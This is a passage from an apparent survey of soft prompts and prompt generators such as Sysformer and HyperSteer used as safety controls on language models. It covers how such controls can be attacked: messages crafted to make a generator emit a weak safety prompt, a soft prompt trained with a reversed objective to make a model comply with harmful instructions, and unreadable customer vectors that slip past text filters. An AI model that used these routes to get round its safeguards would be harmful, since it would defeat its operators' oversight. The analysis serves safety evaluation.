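Training can make prompts easier to interpret. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* puts the soft prompt inside an ordinary sentence during training, after which the model can describe the prompt's effect when asked. But *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* reports that no single description captured everything such a prompt did, and that many partial descriptions together gave a better account.

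A prompt generator is harder to check, because a reviewer who translated a few of its prompts would learn little about the rest, and prompts for similar inputs may differ in ways too subtle for a task description to capture. The reviewer would learn more by testing the generator and the frozen model together on many inputs, as they would test a fine-tuned model.

### Removal, unfamiliar inputs and misuse

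An operator can remove or swap a learned prompt between requests, so a control that works badly is easy to withdraw. However, anyone who downloads the frozen model can run it without DRO or Sysformer, so these methods can protect a company's own service but not weights it has released. Safety fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so released copies keep it, although further training can undo it.

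A generator also gives attackers a new target while it is attached. Sysformer takes the user's message as part of its input, so an attacker can look for a message that makes it produce a weak safety prompt. A fixed prompt does not have this weakness. Jailbreaks designed for ordinary chat models test it only indirectly, and an attack that uses the generator's own gradients would be a harder test.

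Unfamiliar inputs can also cause failures, even when they aren't hostile. HyperSteer, for example, performs worse in other languages. A developer could compare each generated prompt with those from training and switch to a fixed prompt when the difference is too large. This would catch some failures, but an unusual input may still produce an ordinary-looking prompt that is wrong.

The same training can serve harmful purposes. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) trains one soft prompt to make a model safer and another, with the objective reversed, to make it comply with harmful instructions. Sun and colleagues warn that steering could also bypass a model's safeguards or make it misleadingly persuasive. Nordby considers soft prompts fairly resistant to misuse because training them requires a model's weights. That holds for closed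 models, but someone with an open model's weights can train a harmful prompt or fine-tune the model instead.

Advisors that write text don't face this barrier, since they need only ordinary access to a model and a way to score its answers. But their advice passes through the same filters as any other text. If a company let customers send soft prompts with their requests, as Jain and colleagues suggest, it would be running vectors that its staff couldn't read and its text filters couldn't check.
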